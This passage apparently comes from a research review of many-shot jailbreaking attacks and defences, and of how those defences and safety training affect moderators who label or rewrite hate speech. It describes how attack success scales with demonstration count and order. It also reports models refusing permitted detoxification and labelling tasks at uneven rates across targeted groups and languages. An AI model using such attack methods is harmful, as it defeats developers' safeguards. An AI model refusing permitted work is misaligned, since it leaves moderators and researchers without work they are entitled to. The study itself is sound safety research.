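The basic account covers only tasks that appeared in some form in the model's training. Tong and colleagues extend it, with further assumptions, to unfamiliar instructions and to new tasks that break down into familiar steps. The theorist also chooses the list of candidate tasks. Nobody can measure the prior p(t) in a commercial model, so one can explain almost any result afterwards by picking suitable priors. Some researchers instead describe many-shot jailbreaking as implicit fine-tuning, and both descriptions may fit the same behaviour.

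It is also unclear how much models rely on the labels. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) notes earlier work in which demonstrations helped even with corrupted labels. This is consistent with the hidden-task account, since the inputs and layout also carry information about the task. A list of posts with wrong labels is still recognisable as a labelling exercise. But a moderator needs the model to learn what the platform allows, and it can't learn that from wrong labels.

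The most serious objection concerns order. The formula multiplies the demonstrations' probabilities together, so their order should not affect the result. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement called the martingale property. If a model generates extra data from its own predictions and adds them to the prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. They tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial data. They found that the property held over short runs but that predictions drifted over longer ones, and concluded that in-context learning in such models is not Bayesian.

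Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result but argue that it rules out only exact Bayesian prediction. They gave two Qwen2.5 models random sequences made up of two or four distinct symbols and measured how much worse the models predicted the next symbol than an ideal Bayesian learner. After 256 symbols, the gap was between 0.011 and 0.039 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. These figures include a small adjustment that kept probabilities away from zero.

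That supports the theory well as an approximation, at least for simple sequences. But strings of digits are very different from forum threads, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The formula is safest to use here for working out which parts of a prompt could distinguish one task from another. It can't predict how many examples it will take for a particular model to comply with a harmful request.

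### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

If a model learned only that "the assistant complies", even helpful answers to harmless requests would make it more likely to comply with a harmful one. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this on four models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They filled the earlier turns of a conversation with up to 128 demonstrations, some pairing a harmless request with a helpful answer and others pairing a harmful request with a compliant one. Then they sent a harmful request from a set of 1,404 and used a guard classifier to judge whether the model refused. They counted any response other than a refusal as compliance, even a vague or useless one.

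When the total number of demonstrations was fixed, compliance generally rose in three of the models as harmful demonstrations replaced harmless ones. It hardly changed in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | Effect of adding harmless demonstrations | Extra compliance when the harmful ones come last instead of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | Lower compliance | About 19 points |
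| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | Lower compliance | 35 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | No clear effect | About 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | Very slightly higher compliance | No meaningful difference |

Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 points lower with 48 harmless and 16 harmful demonstrations than with no demonstrations. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless exchanges reinforced the pattern of a helpful and harmless assistant.

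The last column comes from prompts with 32 demonstrations of each kind. The demonstrations closest to the final request had the most influence, so their order matters in practice as well as in artificial tests. This clearly departs from the formula, and it means that counting harmful examples would be a poor way to measure risk even for real attacks.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, seems to change how harmless examples affect the model. OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of training. In the version that had only learned to imitate sample answers, harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests. After preference training the effect was no longer detectable, and it didn't return in the final version. Most developers don't release intermediate versions, so this evidence comes from one model.

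For moderators, the most relevant comparison used harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Some came from a collection of safe questions on sensitive subjects. Others were rewritten from harmful requests, for example by changing a request for bomb instructions into one for help building a PC. The results broadly matched those for ordinary conversation, and Dai and Patel conclude that models respond to whether the request is really harmful, not to its topic or style. This is encouraging, but none of their demonstrations paired real hate speech with a harmless task such as labelling it.

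When the answers in the demonstrations began with "Answer:", Llama began 86.9% of its refusals the same way. A moderation program that takes whatever follows that word as the label could therefore record a refusal as a label.

### What a filter would throw away

The labelling prompt contains as much harmful text as the dialogue prompt, so harmful text alone doesn't make a prompt an attack. An attack doesn't need harmful text either, since Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that long prompts can weaken a model's safeguards even when their content is not harmful.

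A defence that makes the model ignore every demonstration that looks harmful would, as intended, remove the compliant answers that drive the attack in the dialogue prompt. But it would also remove the moderator's labels, along with the posts, from the labelling prompt. The model would then have to rely on the instruction and its own prior idea of what "threat" means.

In an invented example of this loss, two policies agree except on veiled threats, which the moderator's policy labels "threat" and the other labels "intolerance". One post in 50 is a veiled threat, so 200 demonstrations contain about four. If each of the four labels is nine times more probable under the moderator's policy, together they favour it by 6,561 to 1. Without those four demonstrations, the odds are even, assuming the written instruction doesn't cover veiled threats, and the model would mislabel many of them.

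Removing only some of the demonstrations could be worse than removing them all. If a prompt has 100 posts that break the rules and 100 that don't, and a filter deletes 90 of the rule-breaking ones, a model could infer from the remaining examples that about 9% of posts break the rules, when the moderator's own sample had 50%. The filter would also remove the examples most similar to a hateful new post, and those examples mattered most in Zou and colleagues' tests.

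How much a filter hurts performance depends on what the examples add. Majumdar and colleagues' best model did about as well with a written policy alone, so a filter might have made very little difference to it. The damage should be greatest where a platform's past decisions contain distinctions nobody has written down. A defence that refuses the whole prompt loses the same information, but at least the moderator can see that it has failed.

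A defence that checked only the outputs in the demonstrations would leave the moderator's labels alone, but it could still remove the compliant answers in a red-team log. A model that treats the log as one long input only has to judge it. If it treats the exchanges as its own earlier turns, it may follow the hundreds of examples of answering instead of the one instruction to judge them. Experiments are needed to show whether models make this mistake, including measurements of whether the internal processes behind a model's refusals depend on the task.

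### Who bears the false alarms

A detector that reacts to harmful text can look accurate overall and still fail most of the people who work with such text. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000,000 long prompts, including 500 attacks and 5,000 legitimate prompts full of harmful text. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks, flags 60% of those legitimate prompts and flags nothing else.

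| Kind of prompt | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| Legitimate, full of harmful text | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| All others | 994,500 | 0 | 0% |

The false-positive rate is 0.3% across all 999,500 legitimate prompts, but 60% for prompts from moderators, classifier builders and extremism researchers. Only 475 of the 3,475 alarms are real, or about one in seven.

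Bayes' rule shows why both descriptions are correct. The detector is more than 300 times as likely to flag an attack as a random legitimate prompt, but only 1.6 times as likely to flag an attack as a legitimate prompt full of harmful text. It barely separates attackers from professionals whose prompts contain such text, and its good overall figure comes from the 994,500 prompts that were obviously not attacks.

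An ordinary evaluation could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 legitimate prompts would contain about five from the affected group and produce about three false alarms. A test set of film reviews and bank queries would produce none. To measure the 60% false alarm rate, an evaluator has to collect prompts from people who do this work and report the results for those prompts separately.

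One successful attack could do more harm than six blocked moderators, which might justify the detector for weapon instructions but is a much less convincing defence for insults. In either case, the company doesn't have to block every flagged prompt. The 3,475 flagged prompts are about 0.35% of the traffic, few enough to put through a slower check that reads the instruction and the outputs in the demonstrations before the company decides whether to block them.

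## Experiments on defences against many-shot jailbreaking

Whether a defence would interfere with a moderator's prompt depends on what triggers the defence. Some defences respond to fake dialogue, some respond to harmful text, and others alter every prompt. Researchers have tested several of them against many-shot attacks and on harmless tasks, to see how much the protection worsens performance. None of the harmless tasks in the experiments below resembles the labelling prompt, which contains 200 hateful posts and their policy labels.

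### Further training at Anthropic

Anil and colleagues first tried additional ordinary safety training. This raised the height of their power-law curve, C, but left its rate of fall, α, roughly unchanged. The model became less likely to comply when a prompt contained few demonstrations, but each further demonstration helped the attacker about as much as before.

In the invented example from the first section, where C is 8 and α is 0.5, an attacker needs 256 demonstrations to make a harmful reply 61% probable. Training that doubles C to 16 raises that number to 1,024, while training that instead halves α to 0.25 raises it to 65,536. A longer context window can therefore make up for the higher C much more easily than for the lower α. Attackers can also combine many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks, which cancels part of the gain from a higher C.

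The team then trained models on the attack. They wrote prompts with up to ten demonstrations, in which the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful. The model learned to give a harmless final answer in all eight combinations. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, C had risen again and α had barely changed. The team also tried reinforcement learning on attack prompts with an early version of Claude Instant and got much the same result.

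Two of the eight combinations paired harmful example questions with harmless example answers, which is the closest this training came to hateful posts with policy labels. After enough training, adding more of these pairs no longer made the desired answer more probable. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned what harmless answers look like, so further examples didn't help. That is plausible, but the curve would also flatten if the model had become worse at learning from examples in general. Separating the two explanations would require demonstrations of something the model hadn't already learned, such as an unusual moderation policy.

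### Text added around the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that need no training. In-Context Defense, a method from earlier work, puts examples of refusals before the user's prompt. The team used 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal from Claude 2.0. Their own Cautionary Warning Defense warns the model before the prompt that the coming question may be a trick or may be harmless, and that the model is free to refuse. After the prompt, it reminds the model to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles".

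Against an attack with 205 demonstrations on requests involving deception, the refusals lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warning lowered it to 2%. Both defences add the same text to every prompt, including those from legitimate users. The team didn't measure how this affects ordinary tasks and left that to future work.

In their summary for general readers, Anil and colleagues credit the same fall from 61% to 2% to one of several methods that classify and modify prompts. This method is probably the warning again. The paper reports no separate test of a classifier that picks out suspicious prompts, so it gives no false-positive rate for one. The summary says only that Anthropic was still studying how such methods affect usefulness. It adds that a shorter context window would stop the attack entirely, but would make the model less useful to everyone with a long document.

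### Stripping role tags and retraining Llama

Chat models use special markers, called role tags, to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A company that hosts a model can use input sanitisation to delete these tags from the text a user submits, so an attacker has to invent other names for the speakers. This method takes no account of what the text means.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery combined sanitisation with training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. The attack examples contained between 8 and 65 demonstrations in which an assistant either answered harmful questions or insulted the user. Half had real role tags and half had invented ones. Each ended with a refusal of a harmful question or a polite answer to an ordinary one. The remaining examples were normal conversations and a few number sequences whose rule the model had to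 work out from examples in the prompt. The researchers included the sequences to preserve in-context learning, and no other harmless task in the mix required the model to learn from demonstrations.

Two language models rated the replies to attacks with 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of questions. The table shows the share of replies they rated appropriate, with a range where the two models differed.

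| Attack | Original model | Tags stripped | Retrained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Retraining also flattened the curve, which it had not done in Anil and colleagues' experiments. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the training examples that contained invented tags. They suspect that stripping tags worked so well partly because a small model has trouble recognising a dialogue with unfamiliar tags, so a larger model might benefit less. For the first set of questions, they estimate that the jailbreak would start to work on the retrained model at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times what their setup could hold.

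They checked the side effects more thoroughly than Anil and colleagues had. Given 200 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench, a test of false refusals, the retrained model refused significantly fewer than the original did. In a parity task, the prompt contained up to 64 rows of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching row of "evens" and "odds", with no instructions. The retrained model learned the pattern as well as the original did. However, its style in long friendly conversations changed. Judges who saw both models' replies preferred the original's in 52–59% of cases and the retrained model's in 20–23%.

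One check did use conversations containing many harmful requests. The assistant had refused them all, and the user then made another. The judges mostly preferred the retrained model's replies. But the correct reply was a refusal, so even a model that refuses whenever it sees harmful text would have passed.

Ackerman and Panickssery describe an unsuccessful experiment in their appendix that may be just as relevant to moderators. They tried adding signals to the model's internal activity to help it distinguish its own words from the user's. Weak signals had no effect on the attack, while strong ones disrupted both the attack and normal in-context learning. This fits Anil and colleagues' worry that the two rely on the same mechanisms, although a crude intervention could disrupt both even if they didn't.

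### SafeEnd: one refusal at the end

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler defence called SafeEnd. It follows the user's final question in every prompt with the same short exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses. SafeEnd needs no detector or retraining, so a business can use it with a model that it reaches only over the internet.

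The idea comes from a theory that treats in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. On this account, reading harmful demonstrations changes a model's internal state in roughly the way that a short period of training on them would. In simplified notation:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ_i ∇Z(x) · ∇L_i

Here x is the final question, Z(x) is the model's internal representation of it, and ΔZ(x) is the change in that representation. N is the number of demonstrations, and η is the size of the training step. L_i is the loss on demonstration i, which measures how badly the model predicts that demonstration's answer. ∇ is the gradient, which measures how a quantity changes with the model's weights. Each demonstration pushes the representation in the direction that makes its answer more probable, so a refusal should push it the opposite way from a harmful answer.

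As evidence, Chen and colleagues plotted how two small models represented one harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose, the representation moved from the region of harmful prompts to the region of harmless ones. If the theory is right, it should reassure moderators, because the effect depends on the answers given in the examples. By the same formula, 200 posts with policy labels would push a model towards writing labels.

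The theory's formula divides by N, so it gives the direction of the push but doesn't explain why 200 similar demonstrations should push harder than 20, unless η also grows. The theory also has a problem with order, because Llama and similar models process text from left to right. A refusal that comes after the question can't change how the model represented the question, only what comes next.

A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to the latest example, as Dai and Patel's results on the order of demonstrations suggest. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they moved the refusal within the prompt. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end.

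SafeEnd also lowered the rate from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from about 10% to between 4% and 5% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear how many demonstrations these figures are based on, because the main results are labelled "32-shot" but elsewhere the paper gives Llama's 63.5% as the result for 64 demonstrations and Qwen's 39.5% for 256. The protection held up to 256 demonstrations on the four models in that longer test.

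The false-refusal figures come from XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless questions:

| Defence | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE, which retrains the model | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

Qwen's rate on OKTest doubled, though from a low base, and the other changes were tiny. Chen and colleagues also tested SafeEnd on two long-context benchmarks: Loong, which asks questions about several documents at once, and LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long texts. Across four models, SafeEnd lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.7 points. SafeEnd therefore does little harm to performance on long prompts, at least when the documents are ordinary.

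### A defence that keeps the user's examples

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, decided against deleting harmful demonstrations, reasoning that changing the user's material could damage the model's ability to learn from it. A moderator whose examples were filtered would have the same problem. The paper's defence is for models that accept both images and text. A separate detector scores the prompt for harmfulness. The system leaves prompts with low scores unchanged and may refuse those with very high scores. For scores in between, the system inserts five harmless demonstrations just before the final question.

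The defence includes a detector because adding eight harmless demonstrations to every prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on general benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.4. When demonstrations were added only if the detector was triggered, the average was 71.5, and the success rate of text attacks on one safety benchmark fell from 53.1% to 24.4%.

The attacks also worked on much newer models than those in the 2024 experiments. Against GPT-5.4, text attacks with adversarially altered wording succeeded 10.8% of the time without demonstrations and 46.9% of the time with 12. Developers therefore still have reason to deploy such defences.

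The detector's training data are a concern for moderators. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 520 harmful inputs written by GPT-5 and 520 harmless questions about pictures. A detector can separate those two groups by subject alone, without learning what the user wants done with the material. The tests of usefulness wouldn't reveal this weakness because they covered skills such as mathematics with diagrams and reading text in images.

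### What the harmless tests contain

OR-Bench includes a "Toxic" set, which models should refuse, and a "Hard" set of harmless requests that models have often mistaken for toxic ones. XSTest contains safe questions that look dangerous. A made-up example is "How do I kill a frozen computer program?" OKTest consists of everyday questions that an assistant should answer.

These tests are good at finding models that panic over a word, and researchers still use them for that. *TERM* (2026), a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity, draws on XSTest and OKTest for its examples of needless refusals that the defence removed. But a short question about a frozen program contains neither harmful text nor demonstrations. The labelling prompt has plenty of both:

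| Test | Many demonstrations? | Harmful text? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench "Hard", XSTest, OKTest | No | No, though the wording may look alarming | A normal answer |
| Parity task | Yes | No | A row of "evens" and "odds" |
| Loong, LongBench v2 | No, but the texts are long | Not by design | An answer about the texts |
| Harmful questions with refusals | Yes | Yes | Another refusal |
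| Labelling prompt | Yes | Yes | A policy label |

A crude defence could refuse any prompt with ten or more harmful demonstrations. It would stop every many-shot attack of that length or longer. It wouldn't change scores on OR-Bench, XSTest and OKTest, where each item is a single question, or the parity score, because digits aren't harmful. It would also do well on the long conversations full of refusals. A paper could report these results accurately and recommend the defence, even though it would refuse every labelling prompt with 200 hateful posts.

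Refusal tests also don't detect wrong labels, which a model may return if a defence makes it pay less attention to the moderator's examples. The parity task measures learning from examples, but only on harmless text, which should not trigger a safety defence.

### Predictions for the labelling prompt

These predictions are inferences from how each defence works, since none of the experiments above included the labelling prompt.

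Stripping role tags should do the least harm, because a list of posts and labels doesn't need any. It could cause more trouble for red-team analysts. If a log still has its original tags, stripping them may remove the only marks that show which lines the assistant wrote, which are the lines the analyst wants judged.

The effect of retraining is harder to predict. In Ackerman and Panickssery's training data, the model broke the pattern after every run of demonstrations with harmful text and replied normally after every harmless one. A model could have learned to break the pattern only when the demonstrated *answers* are harmful, which would not affect the labelling prompt. It could equally have learned to break the pattern when harmful text appears anywhere in the demonstrations, which would ruin the prompt. Adding some labelled hateful posts to the training mix might help the model learn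 the difference, which it can't learn from number sequences.

Anil and colleagues' training seems less likely to cause refusals, since it included harmful questions with harmless answers. But it may have taught the model to disregard the demonstrations, because the right final answer was harmless in all eight combinations, whatever the demonstrations showed. A moderator would then get quick, well-formatted labels that reflect how the model classifies threats instead of how the platform defines them.

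The 20 refusals of In-Context Defense would probably have little effect on labelling, because they come before the 200 labelled posts and had little effect even on the attack. The warning could matter more, because its reminder directly follows the post to be labelled. Chu and colleagues' instruction to check the input for safety reduced translations of hateful text, and a reminder about principles might affect labelling similarly. But the warning also states that the question may be harmless, and a label alone contains little to object to. A modest rise in refusals and added commentary seems more likely than a collapse in labelling.

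SafeEnd looks riskier. It inserts a refusal where the moderator's prompt calls for a label, and if one refusal can outweigh 256 compliant answers, it might outweigh 200 labels too. But models with SafeEnd still answered harmless questions normally, so they weren't just copying the last thing they read. The refusal seems to affect the response mainly when the rest of the prompt is harmful, and it's unclear whether a labelling prompt counts as harmful. Chen and colleagues caution that the added example may interfere with an application's formatting, which could happen with software that expects one label per post.

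The most predictable failure is in Zhang and colleagues' detector, which could easily score a prompt full of hateful posts above its upper threshold. The system might then refuse the prompt before the model had processed any of the labels. If the score fell in the middle range, the system would insert five harmless demonstrations next to the final post. These would show the model the wrong kind of answer unless they were also labelled posts.

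### The missing test

A direct test would use four kinds of prompt, each with and without the defence:

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Final request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful labelling | Hateful posts with policy labels | Label a new post | The policy's label |
| Harmless labelling | Bank enquiries with category labels | Label a new enquiry | The right category |
| Log review | Harmful questions with compliant answers, marked as a log | Judge whether the assistant complied in a new exchange | "Complied" or "refused" |
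| Attack | The same questions and answers, as a dialogue | Answer a new harmful question | A refusal |

The two labelling prompts should match in length, number of labels and difficulty, so that the main difference between them is the harmful text. The log review and the attack contain the same harmful text but involve different tasks. A defence that responds to the task should block only the attack, while one that responds to the text will probably also interfere with the log review and the labelling of harmful text.

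Each prompt should come in versions with 0, 8, 32, 128 and 200 demonstrations, all with the same final items. Some of the posts to be labelled should be harmless, because a defence may react to the last item more than to the examples. The order of the demonstrations should vary between runs. Their layout should also vary between one block of text and separate chat turns, since role tags affect some defences.

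The moderation policy needs a few rules that a model couldn't guess, such as an unusual label for veiled threats. Otherwise a model could ignore all 200 examples and still score well. The damage to learning is then:

loss = [A₀(200) − A₀(0)] − [A₁(200) − A₁(0)]

A₀ is label accuracy without the defence, A₁ is accuracy with it, and the number in brackets is the number of demonstrations. If accuracy rises from 60% to 85% without the defence but only from 60% to 70% with it, the defence reduces the gain from learning by 15 points. If the same calculation for the bank enquiries gives 2 points, about 13 of the 15 come from the defence's specific effect on harmful text.

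Evaluators would also report the refusal rate at each number of demonstrations and the success rate of the attack. They should separately count partial refusals, such as a correct label followed by a lecture. They should report accuracy both with refusals counted as errors and for only the posts the model labelled, because a defence that refuses the hardest posts would otherwise appear to improve the labels. They should also report results for each of the four prompts separately, because an average could hide failures on one of them. The same prompts would work for testing guard classifiers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

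The test needs a fair number of final items, because a model that refuses none of 200 labelling requests could still have a true refusal rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, a platform that checks 100,000 posts a day would miss 1,500 labels daily. Prompt length is not a problem, since the labelling prompts would fit even within the 8,192-token limit that Ackerman and Panickssery worked under.

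## Experiments on labelling and rewriting harmful text

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, so it can mishandle a moderator's material even without an added defence against many-shot attacks. Researchers have measured this on permitted tasks, such as rewriting an insult politely or picking the abusive posts out of a list. Most of these experiments use single posts or small open models, so they are only partly relevant to the labelling prompt with its 200 hateful posts.

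### Rewriting abuse in polite language

Detoxification means rewriting an abusive post in neutral language while keeping its point. For example, "The clowns on this council wrecked our street" might become a complaint about roadworks. The output is less harmful than the input, so a refusal is hard to defend. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify about 47,000 toxic English posts from three datasets. They used a one-line instruction and no system prompt (the standing instruction a business usually supplies).

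They describe each request x and reply y with four yes-or-no functions. The value of t(x) is 1 if the supplied text is toxic, and g(x) is 1 if the instruction itself is inadmissible, for example because it asks the model to endorse hatred. On the reply side, r(y) is 1 for a refusal, and s(y) is 1 if the reply contains needless warnings or moralising. The definitions follow:

- False refusal: g(x) = 0 and r(y) = 1
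- Correct refusal: g(x) = 1 and r(y) = 1
- Partial refusal: r(y) = 0 and s(y) = 1

None of these definitions includes t(x), the toxicity of the text, so a slur in the input can't justify a refusal. Chu and colleagues would disagree, because they want models to stop when the supplied text is harmful. Every request in the experiment had an admissible instruction, so every refusal was a false refusal under these definitions.

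Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% (Qwen3 30B) to 16.9% (Mistral 8B) on the Davidson dataset and from 3.7% (Mixtral 8×7B) to 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) on ParaDetox. HateXplain drew the most refusals, with 11.8% for GPT-4o mini, 19.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.4% for Mistral and 32.5% for Mixtral. Im and colleagues suggest that models refused more often on HateXplain because its posts name so many social groups. Mixtral had the lowest rate on ParaDetox and the highest on HateXplain, so a platform can't learn much about how often a model will refuse its own posts from the model's refusal rate on another dataset.

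These rates count partial refusals, such as a polite rewrite followed by a lecture, the same as complete refusals. A user can delete the lecture and keep the rewrite, so the share of posts that got no usable rewrite must be lower than the reported rates, by an unknown amount.

Microsoft's Phi-4, a language model, judged which replies counted as refusals. Im and colleagues checked 100 replies it had flagged and 100 it hadn't, and its labels matched the human consensus on 87% of them. The 26 disagreements can matter a lot when refusals are rare. Suppose Phi-4 flags 10% of all replies. If all 26 disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be 7.4%. If all 26 were missed refusals, the true rate would be about 33%, because there are nine times as many unflagged replies. The real error is probably somewhere between these two. Comparisons between kinds of post should be more reliable than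 the rates, provided Phi-4 makes similar mistakes on each kind.

### Which posts the models refused

More toxic posts generally drew more refusals. Im and colleagues scored each post with a toxicity classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. Posts in the Davidson dataset averaged 0.84. The posts that each model refused had a higher average, except for Mistral, where the average was almost exactly the same. The difference was clearer on HateXplain. On ParaDetox, two models refused posts that were slightly less toxic than average.

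Swear words seem to matter less. They appeared in about 60% of refused posts from ParaDetox, 50% from Davidson and only 20% from HateXplain, the dataset with the most refusals. Long or grammatically complicated posts were no more likely to be refused than short, simple ones.

To see whether the target of the abuse made a difference, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio for each category c:

R_c = (category's share of false refusals) / (category's share of all posts)

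This is the same as dividing the category's own refusal rate by the average rate. If a model refuses 10% of posts on average, a ratio of 1.63 means that it refuses 16.3% of posts in that category. The averages across all nine models and three datasets were:

| Target or subject of the post | Bias ratio | Refusal rate if the average is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 16.3% |
| Religion | 1.49 | 14.9% |
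| Political ideology | 1.36 | 13.6% |
| Ability | 0.99 | 9.9% |
| Body type | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 8.1% |

The ratios varied by model. For nationality, the ratio was 1.22 in Llama 3.1 and 1.94 in Mistral. For sexual orientation, it was 0.70 in Mixtral and 1.43 in GPT-4o mini. The ratios don't prove that the target itself matters, since posts about nationality might be more toxic or more explicit than posts about gender, but the cause makes little difference to a researcher whose data are missing.

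Refusal rates varied even more by language. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese posts, while Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish ones. The datasets also differed, so some of this gap may come from the posts themselves. Im and colleagues then translated the HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them, and translated the results back, which reduced false refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%.

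The task and, at least in principle, the meaning of the posts hadn't changed, so GPT-4o mini evidently wasn't refusing because it had weighed up the request and found it improper. Im and colleagues think the low refusal rates in Chinese reflect a failure to recognise abuse in that language, which would be a worrying reason for the trick to work. The final texts also resembled the originals only loosely, scoring 0.35 on a similarity measure where 1 means a perfect match. Polite rewriting would lower that score anyway, but a researcher who needs accurate paraphrases should check them.

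### What happens when refused posts disappear

Uneven refusals can distort a dataset even if every label in it is right. In an invented example, a researcher has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are abusive: 400 attack people's nationality and 600 attack their gender. A model refuses 30% of the first group, 10% of the second and none of the harmless posts, then labels everything else correctly. The researcher drops the refused posts and counts the rest.

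| | All posts | Posts with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,820 |
| Abuse about nationality | 400 | 280 |
| Abuse about gender | 600 | 540 |
| Abuse as a share of posts | 10% | 8.4% |
| Nationality as a share of abuse | 40% | 34% |

The model refused only 1.8% of the posts, which looks negligible in a summary of the run, but those posts contained 18% of the abuse. In general, if p is the true share of abuse, a is the refusal rate for abusive posts and h is the rate for harmless ones:

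measured share = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

When a and h are equal, the refusals cancel out and the measured share is correct. A difference between them biases the measured share and can also create a false trend. If the researcher switches to a model that refuses nothing, abuse will appear to rise by about a fifth, from 8.4% to 10%, although the posts are the same.

In a moderation queue, the effect of a missing label depends on what the software does with unlabelled posts. If it publishes them by default, 180 abusive posts stay up, and people attacked for their nationality see a disproportionate number of them. If it holds them for human review, the platform is safer, but its staff have to read the material the model was supposed to spare them. Someone building a toxicity classifier from the labelled posts would have fewer examples of abuse about nationality, and the new classifier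 might miss more of it.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to edit human-written texts, some of which contained hate speech, and removed every text that a model refused to edit to avoid biasing the results. That is reasonable in a study of how models change people's writing, although the conclusions then apply to a somewhat milder set of texts. The same step would bias a study of how common hate speech is.

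Refusals are also easy to overlook. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks them by asking models to repeat texts. DeepSeek often refuses with an error code that normally means a badly formatted request, even when the format is correct. A program that skips failed requests would drop those texts without warning.

The simplest precaution is to keep refused posts in the count and report a range. In the invented example, abuse makes up 8.2% of the 10,000 posts if all 180 refused posts are harmless and 10% if all are abusive. The range is fairly narrow, and a person could replace it with a single figure by reading the 180 posts.

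### Finding harmful posts in a long batch

Moderators often submit posts in batches, and a model that doesn't refuse the task can still miss some of them. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists and asked models for the numbers of the harmful ones. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on three datasets covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

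They first gave the models one sentence at a time. In the table below, the last column follows by arithmetic from the published figures.

| Dataset and model | Truly harmful | Flagged | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Llama | 38% | 71% | 89% | 60% |
| Hate speech, Qwen | 38% | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Offensive language, Llama | 33% | 69% | 89% | 58% |
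| Offensive language, Qwen | 33% | 47% | 77% | 32% |
| Toxic comments, Llama | 11% | 37% | 98% | 30% |
| Toxic comments, Qwen | 11% | 22% | 94% | 13% |

Llama flagged nearly all the harmful text, but mostly because it flagged too much in general. On the hate-speech dataset, it would have removed six in ten harmless sentences. Mistral's results were mostly close to Llama's.

For the long lists, Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the makeup of the prompt and built 128 random lists for each setting:

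| What they varied | Values | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for Qwen and Mistral | Models caught fewer harmful sentences in longer lists |
| Share of harmful sentences | 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% | Models caught more as the share rose; the overall balance was best at about 25% |
| Harmless sentences added around a fixed number of harmful ones | 20 to 200 sentences in total | Models caught fewer harmful sentences |
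| Position of the harmful sentences | First, middle or last third of a 1,500-token list | Best at the beginning and usually worst at the end |
| Type of harm | Explicit or implicit | Explicit harm was easier to find |

When harmful sentences made up 50% of the text, the models were still good at finding them but got worse at recognising harmless ones, and their overall score levelled off or fell. The one exception to the pattern for position was that Mistral, on two datasets, did slightly better with harmful sentences in the middle than at the beginning.

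Even when Qwen was given sentences one at a time, from a set with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive ones, it detected 87% of explicit offences but only 59% of implicit ones. This is a problem for a platform that mainly struggles with veiled abuse, especially if it also uses long batches.

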